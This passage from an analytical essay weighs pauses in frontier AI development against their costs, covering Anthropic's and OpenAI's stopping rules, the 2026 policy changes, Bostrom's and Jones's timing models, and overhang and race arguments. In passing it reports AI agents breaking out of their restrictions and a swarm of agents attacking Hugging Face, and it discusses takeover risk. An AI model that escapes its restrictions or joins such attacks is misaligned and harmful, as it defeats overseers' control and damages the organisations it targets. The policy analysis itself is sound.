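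These statements embarrassed a company that was about to sell shares, which makes it harder to dismiss the alarm as marketing. They do not settle whether building AI was a mistake. Leike moved from one AI company to another that he evidently trusted more, which fits the founders' theory, while Coxon tried both and rejected the theory. People who are satisfied with their employer's safety work also have no reason to resign in public.

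### Stopping rules

A stopping rule is supposed to let a developer build AI and still act on its fears. OpenAI included an unusual one in its 2018 charter. It promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. The charter said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years, but OpenAI has not yet given any company that help.

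Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was much more detailed. It defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Anthropic placed its models at level 2, which meant they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not yet very useful for causing a catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines, or if it could act autonomously at a low level.

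Anthropic promised to test for these abilities during training at least every three months, and whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute takes into account better algorithms as well as processing power. The tests had to leave a safety margin, so that a model would trigger the rule well before it was dangerous. Level 3 required stronger protection against theft of the weights and, before release, safeguards that would withstand determined attempts at misuse. If a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this commitment the core of the old policy.

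Hubinger, then a researcher at Anthropic, called such policies "pauses done right" in October 2023. He argued that people who ask for an immediate pause often don't say what would allow developers to resume, whereas a scaling policy specifies both the danger that triggers a halt and the safeguards that end it. Under such a policy, companies also stop only when there is evidence of danger, which makes it easier for them to agree and for governments to turn their promises into law. This is a good argument for conditional pauses in general, but it supports a company's own policy only if the company will keep to it when stopping becomes expensive.

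Siméon Campos, who works on AI risk management, replied that month that the policies were risk management done wrong. He argued that they did not state how much risk was acceptable and that their vagueness could falsely reassure governments.

The basic difficulty is that the company itself chooses the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the rules. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people its level 3 security had to protect against. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied level 3. Anthropic's reasons, given in the change history of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), were that misuse was more likely to come from jailbreaks than from stolen weights, and that few employees could steal a model. That may well be right, but an outside regulator's judgment would have been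 more convincing.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's promise to stop always had exceptions. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building AI. In October 2024 the company added that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

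In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In the current version, Anthropic argues that the world might become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, but acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen".

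The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to following those recommendations only in certain situations, which depend on its competitors and involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross a threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
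| Strong evidence shows that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The commitments do not cover the situation that the founders feared, in which competitors are close behind and careless. For cases outside the commitments, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. The chief executive and a designated officer normally make the final decision. If they rely on the argument that competitors make Anthropic's contribution to the risk small, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must also approve. Anthropic must publish risk reports and, for highly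 capable models, obtain an outside review if it has removed important information from the public version.

Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. The revised policy is at least more candid, because a company that would not stop alone should not promise to. But people who joined, funded or defended Anthropic because it had promised to stop have a fair complaint. Such a promise matters most when competition makes stopping hard, and Anthropic gave competition as a reason for withdrawing it.

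Under its revised policy, Anthropic considers the threshold for automated research crossed if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the rate of progress and further acceleration seems likely. In an August 2026 report, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

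On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The policy called for Anthropic to record all critical AI development and search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Anthropic also had to pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment and report on its progress. It did not have to halt. Under the version in force in 2025, a similar finding would have required Anthropic to have security strong enough to resist theft by hostile states, or to pause until it did.

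The commitment to delay when Anthropic is alone in the lead would be hard to invoke. It requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and OpenAI had told reporters that it began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "high" capability in an area such as biology needs adequate safeguards before release. At the "critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified sufficient safeguards. But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to remain more protective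 than the other developer, but it decides for itself whether all these conditions are met.

### Whether a stopping rule has halted a model

No published stopping rule is known to have halted the training of a frontier model. The rules have affected how companies release models, and in 2025 they led Anthropic to add extra safeguards against biological misuse to Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI to do the same for its ChatGPT agent. The rules may have pushed both companies to prepare safeguards earlier than they otherwise would have, and Anthropic counts this pressure among its policy's successes. A rule that works well might never cause a halt, because the safeguards would always be ready in time. But an observer would also see no halts if the company relaxed the rule whenever it was about to apply.

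Companies have stopped some work even when no threshold required it. After the break-ins of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training while they investigated, according to Nolan, although Huamani mentions only a pause in some evaluations. In November, Anthropic delayed its next training run and paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called these measures voluntary and unilateral. An AI company can therefore stop some of its work without waiting for its competitors, at least for a short time. Anthropic had declined to promise to do this nine months earlier.

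## What a pause would gain and what it would cost

The value of a pause depends on how people would use the time and what they would lose by waiting. The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause. According to Cognitive Revolution's *AI open letter debate, pausers + what scares us*, the letter proposed common safety standards, new bodies to oversee AI and more investment in safety research, while everyone enjoyed an "AI summer" with existing models. Joep Meindertsma, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a pause would give people time to work out how to build AI safely and how to regulate it.

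### How people would use the time

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) argues that alignment research needs time even if AI systems do most of the work. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He thinks that people who admit humanity might need a slowdown to survive, but still oppose one, are in effect planning to die if a slowdown proves necessary.

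During a pause, researchers could look inside existing models, reproduce known failures and find out whether a remedy removes a fault or only hides it, but they could not study faults that first appear in more capable models. A halt to all training would hinder safety research much more, because most alignment methods consist of training a model and seeing how it behaves afterwards. A sensible rule would therefore allow alignment experiments on existing models. Such experiments can also advance capabilities, so somebody would have to inspect them. Carlsmith points out that a plain halt is easier to design than a regime that also permits safety research and approves further progress, since the inspectors might need to see companies' secret methods.

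A halt can also cover too little. When Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks, it let the rest of its research continue. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

Testers could use a pause, too, to develop tests that a model does not recognise as tests, and to agree on what result should permit further training. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed in *We're not ready* (2023) ending a pause once developers knew how to go somewhat further at negligible risk of catastrophe, and starting another before they went beyond that point. He thought it plausible that this cycle should last for decades. However, testers would have no new models to practise on during each pause, so a test that worked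 on one generation might fail on the next.

Legislators need longer than six months. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and the drafters had to add rules for general-purpose models. A pause would at least keep the technology from changing while they wrote. Their work requires no new models, so stopping development would not hold it up, though it might make the work seem less urgent.

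The same is true of public decisions about whether to build superintelligence at all. Amodei wants more time for public deliberation and says that society must have a say in how people use AI. One objection is that the public cannot yet judge. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, has this line at its head: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." But voters already have a good deal of evidence, even if more capable AI would certainly give them more. More than a billion people use the technology, and a swarm of agents has attacked a company.

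### Whether 2023 was too early

How much a pause would help technical research depends on which models researchers have when it begins. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. That year's models could not act coherently in the world, and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He thought studying their alignment was like learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" by comparison. He was arguing for pacing AI development rather than pausing it, and he believes that if slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, they could greatly reduce the risk by spending that time on alignment.

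Karnofsky took the opposite view in 2023, writing that researchers could already learn a huge amount from the best models available. Later work partly supports him. OpenAI's experiment with a weak model supervising GPT-4 used models that existed in 2023, and the experiment showing that training on insecure code could corrupt a model's general behaviour used one released in 2024. But nobody in 2023 could have studied hundreds of agents organising an attack. Amodei is right that researchers can learn much more from current models, but he exaggerates how little they could learn from earlier ones.

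His argument also proves less than it seems to, because weak models make a pause less useful but not useless. Suppose that safety work had run at only 30% of its normal rate during a three-year pause starting in 2023. In the model of the gap between safety methods and dangerous AI, the pause would have delayed safety methods by 2.1 years and, if it held, dangerous AI by three. The gap would have shrunk by 0.9 years, compared with 2.4 years in the earlier example. The case for having waited is much stronger if the public and the companies will tolerate only one pause, because an early one would then use up the chance of a later one.

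### Patel's question

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence. He quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of OpenAI's agents and messages the agents had exchanged before attacking Hugging Face. Patel replied that pausing immediately would increase the risk of an AI takeover, partly because chips would pile up in the meantime. "Pause to do what?" he asked, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). He would support a pause to make sure that the AI systems about to start an intelligence explosion, a rapid burst of recursive self-improvement, were well monitored, aligned and able to align their successors.

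The question is less awkward for Sanders than for most advocates of a pause, because someone who never wants superintelligence does not need a research plan for building it. Two months later, on Patel's podcast, Paul Christiano offered a plan for people who do intend to resume. Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises his argument that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, and that the laboratories could then no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes alignment as a second condition for resuming.

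Security is the easier of Christiano's conditions to check, because experts can attack a company's defences and see whether they hold. Alignment has no comparable test. Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will find the solution themselves.

Patel's preferred pause also has to begin at the right moment, and experts disagree widely about when that is. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Erdil sees about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for automated research before the company said so. If specialists with access to confidential figures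 cannot tell where the threshold is, a government is unlikely to start a pause just before it is reached.

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he recalls describing Amodei's September proposal as slowing to 50 km/h when the driver ought to stop. After seeing Anthropic's detailed plans in November, he changed the 50 to 85. The comparison assumes that a stopped car is safe, which people who worry about rivals and postponed cures would dispute. But it does give a reason not to wait for better models before stopping. Researchers can learn about dangerous AI from a model largely because the model resembles it, so the most informative moment to stop is also one of the most dangerous. Preparing a halt also takes time, and a government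 that starts drafting the law when the danger is obvious may finish too late.

### How long a pause would have to be

Lifland and his colleagues think Amodei's extra year or two is far too short. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and they doubt that anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed because China was determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

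The disagreement is mostly about S, the date when safety methods will be ready. Amodei's plan could close the gap if those methods are two years behind dangerous AI, but would make only a small difference if they are fifteen years behind. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence supports the longer estimate, since people rarely solve a problem within a year when they don't yet have a plan for it. Automated research could shorten the wait, but only if people find a way to check the results.

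### Lives and prosperity forgone

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, a pause that delayed it would lead to an enormous number of deaths. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate ordinary jobs, has argued against slowing AI for years. He thinks that delay deprives people alive now of longer and richer lives, and that the case for it relies on uncertain assumptions about the danger. Barnett is not being inconsistent by building AI, because he does not share the fears about it.

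About 62 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of the world's 8.2 billion people. For a year's delay to save more living people than die because of it, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. This calculation favors Barnett's side because it assumes that superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived, whereas new medicines need trials, factories and doctors. A pause confined to frontier models would also leave researchers free to use existing AI to look for cures.

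The loss of income is harder to dismiss because it lasts. If AI raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, delaying the change by one year would leave incomes about 7% lower in every later year of fast growth. People in poor countries could wait longer for a decent house or a safe water supply, while people who are already comfortable would still become very rich, though somewhat less so.

### Bostrom's model of timing

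Two formal models weigh these losses against the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who can expect to live about 40 more years on average. He assumes that if superintelligence succeeds, medicine will keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

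If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, with a chance x that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people longer lives on average when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

In practice people could also launch later, after more safety work. Bostrom assumes that people die at a yearly rate of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of the launch begins at p₀ and falls by a fraction f each year. If k = −ln(1 − f), the delay that gives people the longest lives on average is

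t* = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)],

and they should launch at once if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work lowers it by 10% of its current value each year. Then k is 0.105, the expression in brackets is 0.5 × 0.130 / 0.0243 = 2.68, and its logarithm is 0.987. Dividing that by k gives a best delay of 9.4 years. About a fifth of the people now alive would die during the delay, but the average person's expected remaining life would rise from 700 years to about 910. If the starting risk were 20%, the best delay would be eight months.

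Under the formula, the launch should happen once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k), whatever the initial risk was. In the example this is 18.6%. At that point, another year of safety work would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die during that year and miss a launch that would have saved them. The delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column follows from the formula.

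| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Delay if it starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A higher starting risk never shortens the delay, but faster safety work can lengthen or shorten it. The delay is longest when safety work moves at an intermediate speed, because waiting achieves little if the work is very slow, and the work is soon done if it is very fast. According to the top row, people who expect hardly any progress on safety should launch immediately, even at a 50% risk of killing everybody. Anyone who is uncomfortable with that result probably cares about something besides the average length of living people's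 lives.

Bostrom also varies the assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the eight-month delay becomes 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the delay disappears. If people are also modestly averse to gambling with their lives, the delay is 1.1 years.

Bostrom's assumed death rate is less conspicuous but matters more. He sets it at 1/40, which means that 2.5% of people die each year, more than three times the present figure. He chose it to match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, but most of those deaths are decades away, and only the ones that happen during the delay count against waiting. People now alive will probably be dying at about 0.9% a year a decade from now. Putting that rate into the formula raises the best delay in the 20% case from eight months to between nine and ten years. With more realistic mortality,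 his model supports much longer delays than his tables suggest, even for people who care only about the living.

Bostrom's more elaborate version assumes that safety work speeds up sharply once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test it and use it to help them. The best plan is usually to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests during the pause, he finds that decision-makers do better by using the results to decide when to launch than by fixing a date in advance. This supports Patel on timing, as long as developers are willing to leave the finished system unused and can keep it contained, though OpenAI's much less capable agents broke out of their restrictions.

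Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent, and notes that at 58 he would like to survive to 65. Bostrom recommends speeding up in many of his scenarios but denies that his models support any particular policy. He adds that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch of superintelligence, and that a breakthrough against ageing would greatly reduce what people lose by waiting. If people became confident that age-related decline would soon fall by 90%, a delay of 50 years might make sense. A society that used narrower AI to develop such treatments could be far more patient about superintelligence.

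### Jones's model of growth and risk

Charles Jones, whose model of safety spending appears above, took up the choice between growth and survival in an earlier paper. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries a chance δ of extinction in each year of use. Society should keep using it until

v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and people consume about $40,000, so v is about 6. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the right-hand side is 10, and people should go on until they are rich enough for v to reach 10. If δ is 2%, the right-hand side is 5, and they should not start.

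How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing however rich they are. People should then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, so they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. Jones finds the second case more plausible, as do many economists.

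In his second model, people face the extinction risk only once, when they adopt the AI. Let U(g, m) be the total wellbeing society can expect with growth rate g and death rate m. The highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − U(g₀, m₀) / U(g_AI, m_AI),

where the subscript 0 means life without the AI. Jones assumes that growth without it is 2% and that 1% of people die each year.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | 10% growth, and the death rate halves | Infinite consumption at once, death rate unchanged |
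|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly justifies more risk than ordinary fast growth, because rich people gain so little from becoming richer. Longer lives justify much more risk. The median researcher in Grace's 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. With γ at 2, that is almost exactly the highest risk worth accepting if AI brings only wealth, and far below it if AI also doubles life expectancy. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a pause because they differ on how much AI will extend lives.

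If the risk is below the limit, using the AI is better than never using it, but waiting might be better still. Jones acknowledges that he left out the option of delaying until safety work had lowered the risk. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension* (Houlden, 2024) adds the option to pause. Houlden later found an error in the code behind his results, and the corrected version recommends a pause in some cases.

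### If future generations count

Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* leaves future people out of its calculations, though he writes in the discussion that he would not argue this is the correct view or the one he would endorse all things considered. Including future people can change the answer completely, because extinction would prevent every later life, whereas a delay would only postpone the benefits for those born after it.

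We can adapt Bostrom's formula to ignore individual deaths and consider only humanity's chance of a long future. The drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year, an invented figure, and safety work again lowers the AI risk by 10% a year, people should wait until the AI risk falls to about 0.9%. That takes 16 years from a starting risk of 5%, 29 years from 20% and 38 years from 50%. The corresponding delays in his original table are zero, eight months and 9.4 years.

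A greater background danger justifies a shorter wait. If that danger is 0.3% a year, people should accept an AI risk of 2.8%. Binder similarly found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even more. Executives who hope to live to see the cures might therefore prefer an earlier launch than humanity's long-term interests would justify, even if they were honest about the danger.

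In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the highest acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also reduces the death rate. Suppose that AI brings infinite consumption at once and γ is 2. If the death rate stays the same, giving more weight to the future lowers the limit from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, it raises the limit from about 30% to 91%, because longer lives make every later population larger and the model counts a larger population as a proportionally better outcome. People who do not think that twice as many people is twice as good can reject the second result and keep the first, more cautious one.

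For people who care most about the distant future, the worst outcome of a pause would be that AI development never resumed. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than running a moderate risk of extinction. wolajacy attributes AI's rapid progress to a wave of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring a long slump. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear "kind of crazy". She likens it to a person on fire refusing water in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about superintelligence if it is as valuable as its supporters say, and that stopping dangerous AI too late would be far worse than stopping too much of it.

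Grace is probably right that a permanent halt is unlikely, because whoever resumed would gain so much money and military power. But a halt could easily last longer than its supporters intended. The ban on strep A vaccine trials, which she cited in 2022, lasted about thirty years.

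## How a pause could make matters worse

A pause could also increase the danger that its supporters want to reduce. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued this in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. She thought that governments were very unlikely to agree on a worldwide pause, and that a pause in only some countries would make a catastrophe more likely. She also opposed a worldwide pause, because she feared whoever would have to enforce it.

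### Overhang

A pause could create an overhang, which is a stock of unused chips, data or methods that allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Pause For Thought*, explains that such a jump would be dangerous because developers would face an AI much more powerful than any they had seen. Gradual progress lets them find and fix faults in fairly simple systems first.

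The size of the jump after a halt depends on effective compute, which is the compute available for training multiplied by the gain from better methods and data. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year during a halt of d years, a developer could afterward start a training run up to g^d times as large as before.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, and the computing power that a dollar buys is growing by a factor of 1.49. Training efficiency is much harder to measure. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. The table combines these rates.

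| What continues during the halt | g | Largest jump after 6 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed budget buys better chips, but methods stand still | 1.49 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.3 times |
| Chip sales keep growing, but methods stand still | 2.5 | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| Chip sales keep growing and efficiency doubles each year | 5 | 2.2 times | 5 times | 125 times |
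| Chip sales keep growing and efficiency rises tenfold each year | 25 | 5 times | 25 times | 15,600 times |

Without a halt, developers would probably make at least as much progress over the same three years as the last row shows, since the compute used for frontier training runs has been growing fivefold a year. The overhang argument is that a halt would make the progress arrive more suddenly.

The higher rows may also be more realistic, because a halt would probably slow the growth of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, investors tend to pay for somewhat more compute, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to pay for more. A halt would take away the next product, and with it much of the reason to invest again. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* makes the same argument about research and skilled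 staff, and adds that many advances depend on earlier ones, so developers could not make them all at once when the halt ended. A commenter on that essay replied that three new generations of chips in three years would let a billion dollars buy 64 times as much computing power. At the rate Epoch has measured, it would buy 3.3 times as much in the same period.

However, investment would not slow immediately. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so sites already under construction would probably keep opening well into a halt. The reply about investment is therefore more convincing for a five-year halt than for a six-month one, although a six-month halt leaves less time for an overhang to build up.

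It is less clear whether methods would stop improving. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If that is right, much of the apparent progress in methods came from building bigger models, which a halt would prevent. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that a limit of eight H100 chips, a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer uses, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations it catalogued. So researchers could keep inventing during a halt. If they found another method that helps large models most, nearly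 all of its benefit would arrive when large training runs resumed.

In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the argument practically a non sequitur. They argue that building more AIs as early as possible does not solve the problem of aligning them, which takes work that people have to do in sequence. They add that Sam Altman cited overhang in 2023 as a reason to move quickly, then rushed to build far more computing hardware. His conduct is a good reason to doubt that overhang was his real motive, but it does not make an overhang less likely.

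AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes, one in which developers catch up completely after a pause and one in which they resume at their old rate and stay behind by its full length. The truth is probably somewhere in between, as it is in economist Li Gan's model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. At full speed, developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top experts at virtually every mental task. A one-year pause at the start delays the more capable AI by only about five months. In the earlier model of the gap between safety methods and dangerous AI, such a pause would still help if safety work continued during it at more than about 56% of its normal rate.

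Gan also found that an early pause could reduce the danger even if safety research achieved nothing. The developer waits while its models are still fairly harmless, then passes through the more dangerous stages faster because it has more compute. In the example, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, whereas one that begins after month 13 raises it. But Gan assumes that a given advance in capability is equally dangerous however quickly it happens, which people worried about overhang deny. He acknowledges that if fast advances are disproportionately dangerous, catching up after a pause could add to the risk.

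### Displacement by less careful developers

The companies most likely to obey a pause are those that worry most about safety, so a badly enforced pause could leave the least careful developers in front. Anthropic made a similar point in June 2026, when it wrote that a single laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public discussion it wanted. It thought the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and expected to join a pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic released two new models five days after this statement. The release was consistent with the statement, since nobody else had stopped.

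Commenters in *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* disagreed about whether a pause by Anthropic alone would make matters worse. One argued that Anthropic could do this only once, could not undo it, and had very little chance of setting off a global pause. Another replied that losing the lead matters only if Anthropic would have solved alignment in time and the new leader would not. This is a strong reply, because Anthropic's head of alignment science says the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But a new leader might also be worse at preventing misuse, where careful companies have made more progress.

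A national law could solve the problem within one country by stopping every company at once, but Belrose expected the problem to reappear between countries. She predicted that the researchers who cared least about safety would work remotely for laboratories abroad, that illegal laboratories would rent foreign computers, and that other governments would try to attract investment while they had the chance.

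How much this matters for a pause in the United States depends largely on how far ahead American developers are. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's best models were behind by "several months or more". The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a performance gap of only 2.7%, but that figure does not measure how long China would need to catch up.

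Even estimates in months depend on the method. According to Epoch AI, the best models with published weights have been four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, or 8 points on Epoch's index of capabilities. At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can compare a trailing model with the nearest leading model above or below it, or compare trend lines, and that these methods can give different answers.

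The leader could also stop for longer than its lead suggests, because followers make some of their progress by copying, and there is less to copy as they get closer. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) provides a formula for this. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt and its own research continues at a constant speed, then

catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research. The table applies the formula to Epoch's shortest, average and longest gaps.

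| US lead when it halts | China copies nothing | Half of China's progress comes from copying | Four-fifths does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| 14 months | 14 months | 19 months | 28 months |

A pause in the United States alone could therefore last roughly a year before Chinese developers caught up, though this estimate is very uncertain. The AI Futures Project also estimates a year, but Gan's result doesn't independently confirm that estimate, because he uses it to set the importance of copying in his model. In the model, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. But according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, only about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with about 72% in the United States.

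A pause that ends before the leading country loses its lead may reduce the risk even if no other country joins. In Gan's simulations, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for a year and continues its safety research, and 27% if both do. But these figures assume that the danger from both countries ends as soon as either finishes developing its most capable AI. If each country's programme instead remains dangerous until that country finishes, the chance is 79% even when both pause for two years.

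The six-month pause proposed in 2023 would fit within most of these estimates, but the many years of slowdown that Lifland and his colleagues want would not, so they think international coordination is probably necessary. Anyone whose main fear is that China might build AI first would want to end a pause before the United States lost most of its lead.

### Damage to safety research and public trust

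Belrose thought that alignment improves through a cycle in which researchers see a model misbehave, correct it and check the result. A pause in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4, which she considered hard to align much further. As evidence, she pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They spent their time on theory and toy experiments, most of which she judged useless or misleading.

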